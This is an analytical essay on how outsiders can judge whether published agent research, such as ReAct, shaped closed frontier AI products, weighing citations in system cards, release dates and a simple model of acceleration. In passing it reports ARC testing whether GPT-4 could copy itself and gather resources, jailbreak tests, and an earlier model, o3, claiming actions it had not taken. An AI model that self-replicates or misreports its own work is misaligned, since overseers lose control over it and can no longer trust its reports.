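# Evidence for tracing published research into closed frontier AI agent products

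## What a claim of influence says, and how acceleration is defined

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, file editor or command line, and reading the result of each step before choosing the next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell agents built on their most capable models. These frontier agent products are largely closed, meaning that the companies keep most of the training and much of the design secret. But many methods for building agents first appeared in public papers, often with the prompts and sometimes with the code. Outsiders who want to know whether a particular paper shaped a product have to work from indirect evidence: who cited what, which came first, where the paper's authors went to work, what developers remember, what the documentation and any readable code contain, and what happens in experiments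 that remove the technique.

Suppose a researcher who worries about the risks of advanced AI has found a better way to build agents and is deciding whether to publish it. Publishing would help other researchers, including those who study how agents fail, but it might also put more capable products on the market sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. She wants to know how much sooner. She could look at the history of earlier papers, but the usual claim there is that a paper "influenced" a product. That can mean several things, and most of them don't answer her question.

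### The parts of an agent product

An agent is a model plus a harness, in the formula that Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, adopt. The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around it. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires four things of a harness: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface through which the model uses tools; some management of what the model gets to read at each step; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works even if the model ignores its instructions. Anthropic's documentation, which de Macedo cites, describes the company's coding agent Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. (Testers also speak of an "evaluation harness", which is a different thing: software that runs a finished agent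 against a set of test tasks.)

A published idea can get into such a product at five places, and outsiders can see some of them much better than others.

| Where the idea enters | How it gets there | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The paper, and web pages and code that follow it, are in the text from which the model first learns | Almost nothing |
| Later training | The developer trains the model on examples of the method, or rewards it for finishing tasks that way | Usually a general description at most |
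| Harness | Programmers write the method into the loop, the standing instructions or the handling of memory | The product's behaviour, and for some products the code |
| Tool interface | The developer adopts a published format for calling tools | A good deal, because outside programmers need documentation to connect their tools |
| Evaluation | The developer adopts a published test and works to raise the score | The scores it chooses to publish |

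The kind of influence in the first row doesn't require anyone to decide to use a paper. A model can learn a pattern from text about a paper that none of its developers has read.

The visible rows may also be the less important ones. Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the eleven harnesses whose source code Barbaste and colleagues compared, is about 100 lines of Python. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is rough because it mixes different models and dates, but it suggests that much of an agent's capability comes from the model, which is the part outsiders can see least.

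### ReAct

Writers on agents tend to credit the ReAct paper (short for "reasoning and acting") with the basic agent loop. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), ReAct formalized the cycle in which a model acts, reads the result and repeats. Barbaste and colleagues write that this loop underpins most current agent architectures.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, six worked examples before each new question, without changing its weights. People wrote the examples by hand. One asks whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. It begins with the thought that the question is only about the origin of the name, so a search for Milhouse is enough. The search is the next step, called an action. A small program runs it and returns an observation, the first sentences of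 the Wikipedia article, which describe the character but don't explain his name. The next thought is that the origin is missing and that searching the page for "named after" might help. That action returns a sentence about President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous, and the example ends with Nixon as the answer. The model then follows the same pattern for the new question, and the program runs the searches it writes.

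Formally, an agent that could choose from a set of actions *A* can now choose from *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought is a choice from *L*. Its only effect is to add to the text that the model reads before its next choice; it doesn't change the outside world or return an observation.

On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, ReAct got 27.4% right and did slightly worse than reasoning with no searches at all, at 29.4%. (Other researchers have since tested whether the thoughts work for the reasons Yao and colleagues gave.)

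Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful ReAct transcripts. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method they had tried on the 62-billion-parameter one. The original paper had therefore already moved the method from a prompt that anyone can read into weights that can't be read in the same way. This has since become ordinary practice. Developers now train frontier models with specific harnesses in the loop, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), and abilities that used to require harness code become native to the model. Finding no instruction to think before acting in a 2026 harness therefore tells us very little about whether ReAct mattered to the product.

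A claim that ReAct influenced a product also depends on what counts as ReAct's idea. OpenAI's WebGPT, from 2021, had a language model searching and reading web pages, though without written reasoning between the steps. Inner Monologue, a robotics paper from 2022, fed the results of actions back to a language model in a closed loop, and ReAct names it as perhaps the closest earlier work. ReAct therefore did not introduce the loop of acting, observing the result and acting again, but it has a much better claim to being first with free-form reasoning written out between the actions. Anyone tracing ReAct into a product has to choose between these two definitions before starting, because the broader one will turn up nearly everywhere and is little evidence of this paper's influence.

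### Four claims of influence

"ReAct influenced this product" could mean any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. The developers knew the paper.
2. They used it, meaning that they drew on its idea when they built the product.
3. They needed it. At the time they had no other route to the capability, neither a version of their own nor a different method that would have done as well.
4. Its publication made deployment earlier than it would otherwise have been.

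People who build agents read a lot of papers, so the first claim is often true but rarely interesting. A team that already has a working loop might use ReAct's labels without needing them, because outside programmers recognize them. Even when a team needs a paper, the paper may not lead to earlier deployment. The team may have had nothing else to go on when it started work, but would have found the method itself before other constraints allowed the product to ship.

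The top of the list is less strictly ordered than it looks. A paper can lead to an earlier release without being necessary, by saving a team the extra work of a clumsier method. It can do so even if no one on the team has read it, if the team gets the idea from an open-source library or a rival's result persuades management to fund the project.

ReAct also shows why the fourth claim has to be about *publication* in particular. Five of its seven authors worked at Google, and Yao did the work as an intern there, so Google would have known the method without the paper. If Google had kept ReAct to itself, its products would have lost little, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to find the idea elsewhere. The effect of the research and the effect of publishing it can therefore differ from one company to the next.

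*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) draws a similar distinction to analyse when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it. One factor is whether these people can absorb and apply the research, which depends on whether they read it, whether they understand it, and how much they need beyond what is in the paper. A separate factor is what the paper calls counterfactual possession, which is whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves, hearing it from others, or reading another publication. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

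Applied to companies, that argument suggests that a frontier developer gains less time from a given paper than a smaller competitor does, because it employs many of the people most likely to have the idea themselves. This seems right on average, but the argument is weaker for any single idea, because a large laboratory can overlook something simple for a year while its staff work on other things.

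### A simple model of acceleration

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as summarized for a reading group in *Superintelligence 29*, treats an intellectual discovery as making some information arrive earlier than it otherwise would. A publication likewise gives its readers information earlier. Whether the product also arrives earlier depends on what else it requires.

Four quantities are enough for a first model. Let *P* be the date of publication and *I* the date of independent invention, when the developer would have had the same idea without the paper. Let *d* be the time it takes to turn the idea into a working part of a product. Let *M* be the date when everything else is ready: above all a base model good enough to make use of the method, but also the computing power, the safety testing and the decision to launch. The product comes out when both the method and everything else are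 ready, so for *P* earlier than *I*:

release with the paper = max(*P* + *d*, *M*)

release without the paper = max(*I* + *d*, *M*)

acceleration = max(*I* + *d*, *M*) − max(*P* + *d*, *M*)

The second line is the counterfactual, what would have happened had nobody published the paper.

Suppose a paper appears in month 0, the developer would otherwise have matched it by month 9, and developing the method takes six months. The method is then ready in month 6 with the paper and in month 15 without it, but the product also needs a base model. If the base model is not ready until month 18, the product comes out in month 18 either way, and the acceleration is 0. If the base model is ready in month 3, the product comes out in month 6 with the paper and in month 15 without it, so the acceleration is the full 9 months.

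In between, the paper accelerates release by part of the gap. If the model is ready in month 10, release moves from month 15 to month 10, which is 5 months earlier. In general, acceleration equals *I* − *P* when everything else is ready by *P* + *d*. Beyond that point, acceleration falls by one month for each month that *M* moves later, and it is zero once *M* reaches *I* + *d*.

The first three claims can be equally true in the case with no acceleration and the case with nine months of it. In both, the developers read the same paper, built on it in the same way and had nothing better when they started. Their citations and later recollections of it might also be the same. Only the release dates differ, month 18 without acceleration and month 6 with it, and even these are ambiguous. A release in month 18 could also come from a model that was ready early and a method that took 18 months to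 build, in which case the acceleration is again nine months. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs *M*, which companies seldom disclose, and *I*, the date of an event that did not happen because the paper came first.

### Where the model is too simple

Development time can differ between the two histories. Yao and colleagues printed their prompts in full and released code for running the method on GPT-3, an OpenAI model, so a team that copied them might need four months where a team with only its own hunch needed eight. In the example with the early base model, that raises the acceleration from 9 months to 13. But a team that invents a method has already made most of the mistakes and may build the product version faster. If copying takes six months and building on one's own invention takes three, the acceleration falls from 9 months to 6.

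More seriously, a publication can itself move *M*. A striking result may lead a company to buy more computing power or train a larger model sooner. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, tried to estimate this kind of effect for GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. His best guess is that knowing GPT-3 existed sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. He could not separate the effect of the publication from the effects of insider knowledge or the excitement that followed. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues there had begun scaling up language models soon after Irving joined in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". On that account, the publication affected DeepMind's budgets and priorities, although DeepMind already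 had the idea. The interval is wide even though GPT-3 was among the most discussed models of its time, so an estimate for an ordinary paper on agents is unlikely to be more precise.

The date of independent invention also depends on whether other groups' publications count. Suppose a second university group would have published the same method in month 3, and the company would have found it alone in month 9. For the researcher deciding about her own paper, the relevant date seems to be month 3, and with the early base model the acceleration is only 3 months. Shevlane and Dafoe object to this reasoning. They would have researchers set aside what other groups are likely to publish and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. If every university group held back, the company would not have the method until month 9, so the acceleration would be 9 months. The 3-month figure is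 correct for a single paper and the 9-month figure for a field-wide policy, and much of the disagreement about whether publishing matters may come from some people considering the paper and others the policy.

Two further omissions matter for her decision. First, the company's researchers will spend the months they would have needed to invent the method on something else, which may bring another capability forward. *Superintelligence 29* has a note on this under the name "replaceability". Second, she doesn't know any of the dates in advance. If she thinks a base model is equally likely to be ready in month 3 or month 18, her expected acceleration is 4.5 months, the average of nine and zero.

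### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Hardly any evidence proves one of the four claims outright, so an investigator needs to measure how much it should change their confidence in a claim. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the investigator's initial odds for the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds.

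Suppose someone reads a product's system prompt and finds the labels Thought, Action and Observation, in ReAct's order. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of finding them is 60% if the developers used ReAct and 10% if they did not, the likelihood ratio is 6. A reader who had put the odds that the developers used ReAct at 1 to 1 should now put them at 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. If the reader had found only a loop that calls a tool and reads the result, the two chances might have been 95% and 80%, because almost any agent needs such a loop. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.2, and the probability would rise from 50% to 54%.

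The labels are weaker evidence for the claim about timing. Suppose that the paper brought the product forward in half the cases where developers used it, that the labels are equally common in both halves, and that an unused paper had no effect. Discovering the labels then raises the probability of acceleration from 25% to 43%. A statement from the lead engineer that the team built its loop directly from the paper would raise the probability of use to nearly 100% and the probability of acceleration to nearly 50%. Further evidence of use would leave the probability of acceleration there. To move it from 50% in either direction, the investigator needs evidence about *I* or *M*, such as an internal prototype that predates the paper, or test results showing when the base model first became good enough to use the method.

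## Citations in technical reports and system cards

Citations are the easiest evidence of influence to collect. When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, a document mainly about the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some models also get a technical report on what they can do. Many of these documents have a reference list, which anyone can search for a given paper in under a minute. If the paper is there, somebody at the company presumably knew about it, which is the weakest of the four claims of influence. It is harder to tell whether the developers used it, because that depends on why they cited it.

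### Why developers cite papers

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the model's system card, has examples of most of the reasons.

The most informative references name a method that the developer adopted. OpenAI says in the GPT-4 system card that it shaped the model's behaviour using methods from a 2022 paper. People wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained GPT-4 to produce outputs that the second model rated highly. This is close to a direct statement that OpenAI used the paper's methods in GPT-4. But both the 2022 paper and the 2017 paper on the reinforcement learning algorithm came from OpenAI, so it would have had the methods without publishing them, just as Google would have had ReAct.

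Other references identify tests used to evaluate a model. OpenAI ran GPT-4 on RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of 100,000 sentence fragments, and reports that it produced toxic continuations 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. A citation like this shows that an outside publication affected the company's work, since a developer that reports a score has a reason to improve it, but it provides little evidence of how the company built the model. Citations of techniques can also describe testing. OpenAI cites chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, to explain how it tested GPT-4 on grade-school mathematics.

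Much of the card's reference list supports statements about risk. For example, OpenAI cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it warns that capable models may try to accumulate power and resources. An automated citation count would treat this book the same as the paper on the training algorithm, even though the book is clearly not a source of GPT-4's design.

The hardest references to interpret acknowledge similar work without saying whether it was used. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly with what it calls rule-based reward models. A copy of GPT-4 uses a written rubric to classify a response, for example as a refusal in the desired style, and the classification provides an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI describes the technique as "related to" work by Glaese and by Perez, and it also cites a paper from Anthropic. DeepMind published the Glaese paper in September 2022, and Anthropic published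 its paper that December, about three months before GPT-4's release. "Related to" would be accurate whether OpenAI took the idea from DeepMind, already had it and added the reference out of courtesy, or had a rough version and borrowed some details.

### ReAct and the GPT-4 system card

ReAct is not among the 105 references in the GPT-4 system card, although the paper dates from 2022 and some of the references are from March 2023. The card cites six other works on language models that use tools or operate software, but none as a method that OpenAI adopted.

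In the introduction to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI notes that people already use language models for web browsing, as voice assistants and for help with coding. It cites WebGPT, Microsoft's new Bing and ACT-1, a model for operating software from the start-up Adept, as examples of such applications. OpenAI built WebGPT and certainly knew how it worked, but the citation is not evidence that anything in GPT-4 came from it.

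The other four works are cited in section 2.10, which is about connecting GPT-4 to other systems. OpenAI recruited outside experts, known as red teamers, to look for harmful uses before release. One of them gave GPT-4 chemistry tools: a literature search, a molecule search, a web search, a check on whether a supplier sold a compound, and a planner for chemical synthesis. The tester used them to find a purchasable compound similar to a given drug. OpenAI's sentence about such experiments cites the four works after the word "tools". Three are papers on the systems MRKL, Toolformer and TALM, and the fourth is a survey of language models with tools.

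These citations are background reading on the general idea. They can't all describe what the tester did, because Toolformer retrains a model to call tools, while the tester used prompting. Toolformer also can't have shaped GPT-4's original training, which OpenAI says ended in August 2022, six months before that paper came out.

A figure in the same section shows the tester's prompt. The tester lists the tools and tells the model to write a thought, an action and the action's input, read the observation that comes back, and repeat this as often as it needs to. The labels and their order match ReAct's, with an extra line for the input. The transcript that follows also looks like ReAct. GPT-4 uses the literature tool to search for compounds that work like the leukaemia drug dasatinib, picks one and tries to modify it, but gets an error because it has supplied the compound's name where the tool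 needs its structure in a standard notation. GPT-4 then writes that it needs to get the notation first, and uses the molecule search.

OpenAI names no source for this format, so the part of the document that most resembles ReAct does not cite it, although works that resemble the experiment less are cited. The tester may have got the format from the ReAct paper, an open-source library or a colleague, and whoever wrote up the experiment may not have known where it came from. Even if OpenAI had cited ReAct here, the citation would have been evidence about the tester's sources, not the sources used by the people who built GPT-4.

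Footnote 20 of the card describes another agent loop that outsiders built. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources. According to OpenAI, ARC put the model in a simple loop in which it could run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at the task, though it could not fine-tune them and did not have the final model. The footnote cites only ARC's own account of the work. The lack of other citations is not very surprising, because programmers have long used environments that run a command, print the result and wait for the next command, and somebody could put a language model in such a loop without having read a paper about agents.

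### Later system cards

Counting references to agent methods requires a rule, because the word "agent" now appears throughout these documents. A reasonable rule is to count each entry in the numbered list once if the work presents or surveys a way to make a language model use tools or operate software. This excludes product pages, tests of agents and writing about the risks of agents. Each reference's purpose can then be taken from the sentence it supports. For the GPT-4 card, the count is six of 105 entries, which are the six works above. Including the page on Bing and ARC's account of its loop would raise the count to eight.

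| System card | References examined | Agent methods | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | All 105 | 6 | 2 examples of applications, 4 background to outside tests |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | The first 5 | 0 | None to sort |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | The 1 that appears between the overview and OpenAI's own prompt-injection tests | 0 | None to sort |

The first five references in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) are to three published tests, a safety method and an account of an earlier model's misbehaviour. The tests cover attempts to talk the model out of its refusals, questions that have no answer, and questions about charts, which OpenAI asked with the images removed. The safety method trains the model to prioritise some people's instructions over others'. The account describes the earlier model o3's habit of claiming to have taken actions that it had not.

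The same pages discuss agent training at some length without citing agent research. OpenAI writes that it trained GPT-5 to browse effectively. It also gave the model coding tasks made impossible by obstacles such as a missing network connection, and browsing tasks with broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. These passages describe some of the training but don't indicate where OpenAI got its methods for building agents.

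Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed less. Its training section has three short paragraphs, one of them about how to compare scores. The paragraph on reasoning repeats the GPT-5 card almost word for word, saying that the models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. The only numbered reference in the table is to GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for attacking its own models, which it used to train and test Astra. At the end of September, OpenAI added an appendix on its new always-on agents, called Dots. The change log describes them as built on "existing model and agent capabilities". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also has a section on data and training near the front, followed by long assessments of biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities.

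The two later rows of the table sample only the front of each document, so they can't show that OpenAI cites fewer agent papers than it used to. The chapters on agent tests may well cite some. The samples do cover the sections on data and training, where a citation would be most informative, and neither section cites a published agent method.

Anthropic's cards have a similar emphasis. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lengthy, but lists the models' architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, introduces them as one model in two configurations with different safeguards. Anyone extending the count to Anthropic's and Google's cards would need to record the purpose of each reference, because a card can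 cite many papers without disclosing how the company trained the model.

### Patent citations compared with managers' reports

Economists have faced a similar problem for decades with patents, which cite earlier patents and other documents. Researchers have often used these citations to measure how much companies learn from universities. In *Lens or Prism?*, Roach and Cohen (2012) tested this measure by comparing the citations in companies' patents with what managers of the same laboratories reported about their sources.

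The managers answered the 1994 Carnegie Mellon Survey, which covered their laboratories' work over the previous three years, including their use of research from universities and government laboratories. Roach and Cohen then collected patents the same companies applied for between 1991 and 1993. A large company may have several laboratories, so they assigned a patent to a laboratory only if at least one inventor lived within 35 miles of it. This gave them 676 industrial laboratories, with annual budgets from $30,000 to over $1 billion. They also looked up the authors' institutions for the papers these patents cited, to see which papers came from public research.

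They describe the errors with a small model. Let *k* be the true flow of knowledge from public research to a laboratory, and *k*c the flow as citations measure it:

*k* = β₁*X*₁ + β₂*X*₂

*k*c = α₁*X*₁ + γ*P* + *v*

Here *X*₁ stands for the parts of the flow that citations pick up and *X*₂ for the parts they miss. *P* stands for reasons to cite that have nothing to do with learning from the cited work, and *v* is random noise. If citations pick up *X*₁ at its full weight, so that α₁ equals β₁, then subtracting the first line from the second gives

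*k*c = *k* − β₂*X*₂ + γ*P* + *v*

Roach and Cohen call the missing part, β₂*X*₂, errors of omission, and the spurious part, γ*P*, errors of commission. These errors can offset each other, so the number of citations can be right even when most of them are wrong. Suppose a team draws on ten outside ideas, cites three of them and adds two papers that it didn't use. It has five citations, which is 10 − 7 + 2. If it adds seven unused papers instead, it has ten citations, one for each idea it used, but seven of them are wrong.

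Errors of omission don't cancel out in a large sample the way random errors tend to, but earlier studies mostly treated the errors as random. A laboratory that learns mainly from academic consultants will seem to learn very little, no matter how many such laboratories a study includes.

To find the errors, Roach and Cohen related the same set of factors to both the citations and the managers' reports. If a factor is associated with the reports but not with the citations, the citations are probably missing some of the learning. A factor that is associated with citations but has no clear connection to learning is probably a source of spurious citations.

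Patent citations reflected knowledge that came through open channels such as scientific publications, and public research that had prompted new projects. They missed what companies learned through contracts with academics, such as consulting and joint research. They also missed the use of public research in companies' own basic research, perhaps because basic research leads to fewer patents, and only partly reflected its use in solving technical problems that came up during a project. Citations also varied with how companies protected their inventions and with their strategies for citing. A company that expects a rival to challenge its patent in court may cite more sources to make the patent harder to overturn. The omissions seem to have mattered a lot, since using citations as the measure in an illustrative analysis substantially underestimated how much public research helped companies innovate.

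References to papers and other non-patent documents matched the managers' reports better than references to patents, which most earlier studies had used. This is probably because references to patents serve a legal purpose, marking where an earlier invention ends and the new one begins, and because patent attorneys and examiners influence the list as well as inventors. University scientists also report most of their results in papers, so a company that learned something from a university probably learned it from a paper rather than a patent.

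The managers' reports are also imperfect, and Roach and Cohen assume that errors in the survey are independent of errors in the citations. If managers who admire academic science both encourage citing it and overstate how much they use it, the two measures will agree more than they should, and citations will seem to measure use more accurately than they do. I expect this to be a modest problem for the findings about omissions, because the two measures disagree there.

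### What carries over to system cards

Most of the omissions probably occur at AI companies too. A system card wouldn't show that a new employee explained a method to colleagues or that a programmer found a bug fix in a paper, just as a patent wouldn't show a consultant's contribution.

The developer chooses every reference in a system card, whereas a patent examiner can add references that the applicant left out and may never have seen. A reference in a system card is therefore better evidence that somebody at the company knew the work. But no examiner searches for missing references and adds them, and a developer faces no penalty for leaving a paper out.

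Spurious citations also have different causes in system cards. A company has little need to defend a system card in court, but it may cite papers to show that it takes risks seriously or to draw attention to its own research. Safety papers are therefore more likely to appear than capabilities papers. The GPT-4 system card fits this pattern, since most of its references to adopted methods concern training the model to behave safely. In the accompanying report, OpenAI states that it is withholding the architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method because of competition and the safety implications of large models.

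OpenAI also asked forecasters how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect the speed of AI development elsewhere. They predicted that waiting another six months, or launching more quietly than with GPT-3, would reduce the acceleration. A company that takes these forecasts seriously has a reason beyond commercial secrecy to leave its methods out of public documents. It is therefore least likely to acknowledge using papers that describe better ways to build agents.

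Roach and Cohen studied several hundred laboratories at once. Even if companies cited honestly, a measure that works tolerably well on average could still be wrong about any particular paper and product.

### Company papers at conferences

Companies cite their sources in conference papers as well as in system cards, and conference reviewers often ask for missing references. But the share of conference papers that come from companies has fallen.

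*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 and identifies their funders from the acknowledgements. Companies funded 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. This measure probably misses many papers by companies' own employees, who have little reason to list their employer as a funder.

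*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used authors' affiliations instead. The researchers had a language model classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024, and found that the share with at least one author from industry has declined notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Two different measures therefore show the same trend. Neither shows that companies publish fewer papers. The five conferences grew from 1,206 papers a year to 12,026 over the same decade, so a company could publish more every year and still account for a smaller share.

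For tracing influence, a change in which papers companies publish would matter more than a change in how many they publish. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products, and that what they still send to conferences may be essentially academic research, or work that no longer gives them a competitive edge. They offer this as a possible explanation for why, since 2018, papers with industry authors have tended to document their code, data and experiments more thoroughly than academic papers. If they are right, a company's well-documented papers are a poor guide to what is in its products. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies are moving to their own channels, and give the reports on ChatGPT's GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA as examples. Such reports don't have to go through conference review.

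Gnewuch and Ruas's citation data offer little evidence that company researchers mostly read each other and ignore university work, at least in the papers they publish. Gnewuch and Ruas describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, but industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded papers more than the average across funding types by a margin of only 2%. The tendency to cite papers with the same type of funding is stronger among papers with public or non-profit funding, and the equivalent tendency is also stronger among unfunded papers.

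### How much a missing citation should count

The likelihood ratio from the previous section also applies when a citation is absent. Let *c* be the chance that a document cites a paper if the developers used it, and *f* the chance if they did not. Finding the citation has a likelihood ratio of *c*/*f*, and not finding it has a ratio of (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*).

To use invented numbers, a university paper on agents might have an 80% chance of citing research it used and a 10% chance of citing research it didn't use. A missing citation then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.22, which lowers a 50% probability of use to 18%. A system card might have a 5% chance of citing research used in the product and a 2% chance of citing research that wasn't. A missing citation then has a ratio of about 0.97, which lowers the probability only from 50% to 49%. Finding a citation would raise it from 50% to 71%,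 though the increase would be smaller if the citation only gave background for a test.

The exact figures could be very different, but *c* is unlikely to be large for agent methods in these documents, given how much the developers withhold. The people who write the card may not have built the product, and those who did may not know which paper an idea came from. In the AI papers that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, citations were most often to work from two years earlier, and citations to older work dropped off quickly. By late 2026 ReAct was four years old, and alternating between reasoning and tool calls had become so ordinary that an engineer might not think to cite it.

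Researchers should be able to replace the invented value of *c* with an estimate by taking methods that a company has confirmed using, in its own readable code or in its developers' accounts, and counting how many of the original papers its system cards cite. If the cards cited most of them, a paper's absence from the cards would start to be useful evidence that the company had not used its method.

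## Dates of publication and release

Dates can sometimes rule out a paper's influence on a product when citations leave the question open. If a developer finished part of a product before anyone there could have read a paper, the paper had no effect on that part. A later date does not show that the paper had an effect, because most work that appears after a paper was not influenced by it. Ruling out influence also requires knowing when the developer finished the part, and companies usually announce only the launch date of the whole product.

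### ReAct and GPT-4

GPT-4 is a useful case because OpenAI disclosed in the system card that training finished in August 2022. Yao and colleagues posted the ReAct paper on 6 October 2022, so it cannot have shaped that training run. OpenAI put the cut-off for the vast majority of the pre-training text at September 2021, with a small amount of later material.

ReAct could have influenced anything OpenAI did to GPT-4 after the paper appeared in early October 2022. OpenAI was still adjusting and testing the model between then and its launch on 14 March 2023, 159 days after the paper. It could have tuned the model on transcripts in ReAct's format, or written the format into the software around it. The outside tester with the chemistry tools was using a very similar format before the launch. ReAct could also have influenced later versions of GPT-4. In June 2023, eight months after ReAct, OpenAI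 released versions that it had trained further to recognize when to call a programmer's function.

The August date rules out influence from the published ReAct paper, but the idea could have reached OpenAI earlier. OpenAI had built WebGPT in 2021, and somebody there could have heard about ReAct from its authors during the summer of 2022. That would have been an effect of the research rather than of its publication.

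### Six papers and six launches

The table below pairs ReAct, Toolformer and four other papers with products that have a similar feature. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of test tasks that an agent carries out on a computer desktop, and Anthropic later launched a feature that lets Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to search while it reasons. OpenAI's deep research is an agent that browses the web and writes a report. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) presents commands that help a model read and edit code, and Claude Code also reads and edits code. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes software in which several agents work on a task by exchanging messages, and Anthropic has since added teams of agents to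 Claude Code.

| Research | First public | Product | Launch | Gap | What the order rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6 October 2022 | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 159 days | Any effect of the paper on the training that ended in August 2022 |
| Toolformer | 9 February 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | 23 March 2023 | 42 days | Any effect of the paper on plugin work before 9 February |
| OSWorld | 11 April 2024 | Claude's computer use | 22 October 2024 | 194 days | Any use of the published test before April 2024 |
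| Search-R1 | 12 March 2025 | Deep research | 2 February 2025 | −38 days | Any effect of the paper on the launch version |
| SWE-agent | 2 April 2024 (code) | Claude Code | 24 February 2025 | 328 days | Only an effect on work before April 2024 |
| AutoGen | 16 August 2023 | Agent teams in Claude Code | 5 February 2026 | 904 days | Nothing of interest, since Claude Code is newer than the paper |

Search-R1 is the only paper published too late to have influenced any part of the launch. Its developers describe their software as an open alternative to deep research, so any influence probably ran from the product to the research. OSWorld was published early enough to have influenced Anthropic's product, though the dates alone do not show that it did. Anthropic's launch announcement reported a score on the OSWorld test, which establishes that the company used it.

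The dates in the table depend on what counts as publication and release. Yang and colleagues released SWE-agent's code in April 2024 and the paper in May, and a programmer could have copied the method from the code alone. Claude Code's February 2025 launch was a limited preview. Using the general release on 22 May 2025 instead would make the gap 415 days. Anthropic had also described a research feature built from several cooperating agents in June 2025. Treating that as the relevant product would make the gap for AutoGen 22 months instead of almost 30.

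### Dates that companies rarely disclose

The most important date for judging influence is when the developers stopped changing the relevant part of the product. Suppose a product launches 60 days after a paper is published, but the developers stopped changing its main loop 45 days before launch. They had only 15 days to read the paper, decide it was useful and build it in. If they stopped 65 days before launch, the paper had no effect on the loop, although the publication and launch dates are the same.

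About seven months passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its launch. A paper from the winter of 2022, after training had ended, therefore looks like a possible source to anyone who knows only the launch date. A company may also hold back a finished feature until a safety test is complete, a rival launches or a better model is ready.

The start of the work is also usually hidden, and it can come before the model exists. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a subset of a standard programming test, and registered further predictions for the test before GPT-4's training was complete. A team with forecasts like these can start designing a product around abilities that no existing model has. A working prototype from before a paper's publication is good evidence that the team didn't need the paper to begin,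 although the team may have improved the prototype with something it read later.

The date when someone at the company first saw the research can be earlier than publication, because authors send drafts to colleagues, give talks and submit papers to reviewers who may work at AI companies. It can also be much later, if nobody there notices the paper until a software library or a rival makes the method popular.

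### Short and long gaps

A short gap between a paper's publication and a product's release may suggest copying, and some ideas can be copied very quickly. A programmer could prototype a loop as simple as Mini-SWE-agent's within days, but an idea that requires training a new model takes longer. If the gap is shorter than the shortest plausible time to build the feature, the developers must have started before publication, and either had early access to the research or had the idea themselves.

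But parallel work would also produce short gaps between a paper's publication and a product's release. Two teams that have the same new model and see the same failures may try the same remedy in the same month. Studies of twin discoveries, in which separate teams publish the same finding at almost the same time, rely on such cases.

Short gaps between a paper's publication and a product's launch also arise by chance, because there are many papers. If papers on some agent technique appear at random, at an average rate of one a month, the chance that at least one appears in the six weeks before any given launch is about 75%. Someone who searches backwards from a launch will therefore usually find a paper that seems to have appeared just in time to influence the product.

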